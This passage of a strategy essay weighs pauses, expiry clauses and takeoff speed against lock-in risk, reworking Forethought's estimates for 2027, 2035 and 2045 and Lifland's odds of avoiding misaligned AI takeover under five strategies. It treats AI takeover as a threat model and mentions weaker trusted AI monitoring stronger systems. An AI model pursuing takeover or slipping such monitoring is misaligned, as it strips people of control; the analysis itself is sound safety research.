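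The argument also assumes that time during takeoff is worth more than time beforehand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this was true for safety research. Lawmakers can also use the later time to respond to products that people already use. One reader guesses that a pause gains about six months now but loses three months later. Another thinks that a month of alignment research during takeoff is worth ten beforehand. If both are right, the three later months are worth 30 early ones, so keeping them is worth giving up the six that a pause would gain.

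Starting takeoff earlier to make it slower is a bad trade for work that needs calendar time. A five-year treaty negotiation does not go ten times faster during takeoff. If diplomats lose six months before takeoff and gain three during it, they have three months less in total. Starting early could therefore help researchers understand dangerous AI while leaving governments less time to agree on what to do about it.

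Another reader objects that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have more control over when takeoff starts. If they start it earlier and it turns out to be fast anyway, they have lost preparation time and gained nothing.

The way companies bring takeoff forward also affects its speed. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the combined result of spending, better hardware and better software. Takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, so companies that reach it by spending more have made fewer of the possible software improvements by then. AI can then make the remaining improvements very quickly. Companies that spend more on training also have larger computers, so they can run more AI researchers as soon as training ends.

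In one version of the model, companies use up their room for extra spending three times faster before takeoff, and the peak speed of takeoff rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, and the author warns that the model may be wrong in important ways. A reader points out that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, although it grows as the world makes more AI chips, so the model probably underestimates the benefits of spending early. But the model shows that starting earlier is not enough to make takeoff slower. A pause on software research can speed up takeoff for much the same reason as extra spending.

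The case for going early is also weaker than it was in 2023. Plan A argues that a slowdown now needs China's agreement, so cooperation among a few Western companies would no longer be enough. Altman's emphasis has changed too. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House signing, and Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

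### Expiry dates and review clauses

People can also gain time by making early decisions temporary. The Coronavirus Act gave the British government sweeping powers after only a few days of debate, but Parliament limited most of them to two years and could vote every six months on whether to end them. Most of the remaining temporary powers lapsed in March 2022.

An expiry date does not guarantee a fresh decision. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress put expiry dates on 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A review can also remove the chance of later reviews. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That may have been wise for nuclear weapons, but the same choice would be risky for a constitution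 written in a month.

Expiry can also remove a useful safeguard. New START expired in February 2026 with no treaty to replace it. When a safety rule has an expiry date, its opponents only have to block renewal, which is usually easier than winning a vote to repeal it. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions better than protections. For example, a company's licence to train more powerful models could end after six months unless regulators renewed it, while its duty to report accidents continued until lawmakers replaced it.

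The date also has to come soon enough. MacAskill's temporary constitution would last a year, but if capability grew thirtyfold a year, the first window would close after eight months. The convention would need to meet sooner or combine the constitution with a pause. Whoever governed under the temporary constitution might also use the year to gain control of the next convention. The delegates could reduce this danger by denying the temporary government the power to call that convention.

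And no clause can reopen an irreversible decision, such as launching settlement probes that nobody can call back.

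## Whether many small windows are safer than one short one

A slower takeoff can split one crowded lock-in window into several. Each is easier to handle but adds another chance to make a permanent mistake. Whether the total risk falls depends largely on whether people can repair their mistakes and whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

### One window against ten

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a fast takeoff has a single short window with a 30% chance of a bad permanent outcome, while a slow takeoff has ten windows with a 5% chance each. If the ten are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The slow takeoff therefore has about a 40% chance of at least one bad permanent outcome, which is worse than the fast one even though each window carries one-sixth of the risk. The two takeoffs are equally risky if the chance is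 about 3.5% in each of the ten windows. At 5% each, the slow takeoff is safer only if it has six windows or fewer.

Experience could change this result. If people learn enough from each window to cut the risk at the next one by a tenth, the total risk falls from 40% to 28%, slightly below the single window's risk.

Another way to compare the two takeoffs is by the average number of matters that go badly. If a single winner settles all ten matters in the fast takeoff, and a bad winner gets all of them wrong, an average of three go badly, compared with 0.5 in the slow takeoff. In this example, the fast takeoff is better if a single failure is enough to ruin the future, but the slow takeoff is much better if each failure only makes the future somewhat worse.

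### Whether people can repair mistakes

If people in the slow takeoff can repair four in five mistakes before they become permanent, the risk at each window falls from 5% to 1%, and the total risk across all ten falls below 10%. Repairing three in ten mistakes would be enough to match the risk of the single window.

This comparison assumes that nobody can repair a mistake in the fast takeoff. If people could repair four in five mistakes in the fast takeoff too, the single window's risk would be 6%, and it would again be the safer option. The case for many windows therefore depends on extra time making mistakes easier to repair.

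More time between thresholds probably helps regulators correct ordinary rules. A regulator can rewrite a bad licensing rule if it has two years before the next threshold, but probably not if it has two weeks. Extra time does not help after an irreversible step, and Plan A tries to avoid such steps. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide on a Japanese company's website, lists reversibility as one of the plan's four principles. The plan favours progress from larger training runs over progress from better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a leaked algorithm.

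But a longer transition can give more people the means to make an irreversible mistake. In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Davidson points out that more and more companies and countries would gain the chips and software for a very fast intelligence explosion during the 2030s. If 20 independent projects each had a 1% chance of secretly starting one in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 18%.

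### How one mistake can lead to another

The ten windows are unlikely to be independent, since the same government may handle all of them with the same AI advisers. Suppose there is an 80% chance that this government is competent and faces a 1% risk at each window, and a 20% chance that it is incompetent and faces a 21% risk. The average risk per window is still 5%, but the chance of at least one bad outcome is 26%, compared with 40% if the windows were independent, because the failures are concentrated in fewer of the possible futures. An incompetent government would have about a 90% chance of at least one failure, and would probably be worse at repairing its mistakes.

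Mistakes can also cause further mistakes, which raises the total. If a small group gains control of military AI and stages a coup, it will make most of the later decisions. People who have gradually lost their influence over the courts will find it harder to protect their influence over taxes. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives the example of a catastrophe that kills billions of people without ending civilisation. The survivors might be less democratic, less cooperative and less open to new moral ideas, and so less likely to create a great future.

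In the example where people repair four in five mistakes, the total risk was just under 10%. Suppose the first mistake does lasting damage even if people repair it, so that every later window has a 20% chance of a mistake and people can repair only half of those mistakes. The total risk then doubles to about 20%. Early windows that affect who holds power therefore deserve the most care, because a mistake there could make later mistakes more likely and harder to repair.

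### Risk per year and risk per step

The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* distinguishes two kinds of risk and credits the distinction to Bostrom. State risks build up over time even if nobody makes a decision. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risks come from moving to a new situation, such as launching a superintelligent AI, and do not generally grow with how long the move takes.

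A slow takeoff gives people more time to prepare for each step but exposes them to state risks for longer. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) warns that the world might become more dangerous as AI approaches human level, because AI might help more people make biological weapons or raise the stakes of competition between countries enough to start a major war.

Suppose the ten windows have a total risk of just under 10%, as in the case with repair and no lasting damage, and war and engineered disease add a risk of 1% a year until the transition ends. A slow takeoff that lasts about 25 years is then as risky as the single window, at 30%. If war and disease add 3% a year, the risks are equal after about eight years, and at 0.1% a year, after about 250. These figures assume that the yearly danger stops when the transition does. If nuclear weapons stay just as dangerous afterwards,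 finishing the transition quickly doesn't reduce that part of the risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model how the speed of technological development affects both kinds of risk. They study extinction and equally complete, permanent losses of welfare, so their results cover only the worst forms of lock-in. In the version without any policy response, risk per year is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ (zeta). Going twice as fast multiplies the yearly risk by 2 to the power ζ but halves the number of years, so for small risks:

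total risk at double speed ≈ original total risk × 2^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 0, all the risk is state risk, and doubling the speed halves the total. If ζ is 1, each step is equally risky however quickly the steps come, so speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2, steps are more dangerous when they come closer together, and doubling the speed doubles the total.

Slowing down reduces the total risk only if ζ is above 1. A value above 1 is plausible when windows are shorter than a government's response time, because a government that could handle two decisions in turn might fail at both if they came together. It is much less plausible when windows are already long. A government that needs 12 months to act gains little from having 50-month windows instead of 25-month ones, but it spends twice as many years exposed to war and disease.

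Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies can afford to give up more for safety, so growth may raise risk at first and lower it later. In one of their examples, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and a ten-year leap in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is usually above zero and may easily be high. These are weak grounds for favoring a fast AI takeoff, because the effect of speed on step risk is ambiguous in the 2024 paper, and its more optimistic results assume that all technologies speed up together and that governments respond well.

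Bostrom suggests that a short delay may capture much of the safety benefit of a long one. In his model, safety research advances very quickly for weeks or months once developers have an AGI to study, then fairly quickly for about a year, and then much more slowly. The best pause before full deployment is often a few months or years. He considers only people alive today, who would lose a great deal if better medicine came later, and he leaves out lock-in. Someone who also cared about future generations would probably accept a longer pause, but would still have to weigh shrinking safety gains against the risk in each additional year.

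### Forethought's estimates for three dates

MacAskill and Taylor's note, published in January 2026, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each date, they estimate the chance of a "near-best" future, assuming that AI does not take over. They do this by multiplying four probabilities, each of which assumes success in the rows above it:

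| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
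| Published total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if the people who hold them would reach near-best values through careful reflection. The fourth row covers failures such as fixing values too early or failing to make deals that would benefit people with different values. MacAskill and Taylor set a fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future if all this goes well, to 1 for every date, so the totals are useful only for comparing dates. Taylor's rows for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, which is slightly more than the published total but still the lowest of Taylor's three.

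Taylor and MacAskill both rate 2035 as the best date. On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more with 2035 than with 2027, and 93% more than with 2045. On MacAskill's figures, it is worth 54% more than with 2027 and 58% more than with 2045.

The main reasons they give are that power is more likely to become extremely concentrated if AI automates its own research early, and that authoritarian countries, especially China, are likely to have more influence if it happens late. Taylor's estimates for the first row show how these compare:

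| Taylor's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US gains a decisive strategic advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Coup, if the US is dominant | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| China gains a decisive strategic advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extreme concentration, if China is dominant | About 50% | About 50% | About 50% |

Multiplying each pair of rows gives the risk that comes through each country. Going from 2027 to 2035 removes about 13 percentage points of risk through the United States and adds 10 through China. Going from 2035 to 2045 removes only another three points through the United States and adds another 10 through China.

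MacAskill uses different inputs but reaches the same ranking. His estimate of the chance that any country gains a decisive advantage falls from 90% to 75% to 60%, and his estimate of the chance that the United States wins the race to AGI falls from 95% to 80% to 50%. He puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50% in China and between 10% and 20% in the United States, depending on the date.

The argument about China therefore relies on two judgments. One is that a later date gives China a better chance of leading, because it may learn to make advanced chips itself and may expand industrial production faster. The other is that Chinese dominance would be much more likely than American dominance to leave power with a few people. If Taylor had used the American coup risk for both countries, the risk of extreme concentration would fall with each later date, from 21% to 8.5% to 6%.

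Davidson has a related worry about Plan A, which would let China nearly catch up in computing power and algorithms. If the deal collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race that followed. Davidson still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover much more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance.

War and engineered disease make little difference to the totals. Taylor's estimate of the risk from catastrophes other than AI takeover rises only from 3% for 2027 to 5% for 2045. With later dates, there are more years in which a war could start and more people able to make biological weapons, but also more time to prepare. Taylor notes that the risk of war may not rise or fall steadily with takeoff speed. In a very sudden takeoff, one side might win before the other noticed a reason to fight, while a very slow one would leave time for treaties.

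The ranking depends mostly on the numbers with the least support. On the first row alone, 2035 is only 5% better than 2027 for Taylor and 8% better for MacAskill. Most of the advantage comes from the third and fourth rows. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about the fourth. Both add that they could easily have ranked the earliest date first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

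In the note, MacAskill and Taylor also vary when takeoff starts. They assume that a later takeoff is likely to be slower, because the fastest feedback loops are likely to start first and because whatever makes AI hard to improve would both delay takeoff and slow it down. Their comparison between 2027 and 2035 therefore combines a slower takeoff with eight more years of preparation and a different balance of power. It cannot show how slow and fast takeoffs would compare if both began in 2027.

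Leaving out AI takeover also matters, because MacAskill and Taylor expect takeover to be less likely with later dates. Safety research would have more time, and in a slower takeoff developers could use weaker AI systems that they trust to monitor stronger ones. But today's models learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, which favors an early date. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 50% for 2035, the chance for 2045 would have to be about 79% to make the later date better on MacAskill's totals, and about 97% on Taylor's.

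The note suggests that experienced people who can immediately start work on preventing AI takeover should focus on early dates, and that funders of such work should focus on dates closer to 2035. It tentatively recommends that people trying to improve the future in other ways plan for 2045.

### Estimates for takeoffs of different lengths

Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, has estimated outcomes for five strategies that would produce takeoffs of different lengths. Hamamoto reports the figures from Lifland's supplement to the plan. They assume that the United States attempts each strategy from early 2029, and they measure takeoff from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over:

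| Strategy | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| Physical sabotage of China's AI projects | About 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| Domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
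| Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Longer takeoffs have better odds in these estimates, but length explains only part of the difference. The two shortest takeoffs differ by little more than a month, yet their chances of avoiding takeover differ by 15 percentage points. Sabotage makes takeoff twice as long as domestic regulation does, but the chance of avoiding takeover is only five points higher and the chance of a great future is no better. Plan A also makes research public and spreads power among more companies and countries, so time alone does not explain its better odds. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures.

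In Lifland's estimates, the chance of avoiding AI takeover is 25% in the race and 72% under Plan A. If a great future requires avoiding takeover, the chance of a great future once people have avoided it rises less, from 40% to 58%. On these estimates, the slower strategy helps people keep control of AI much more than it helps them make good decisions afterwards.
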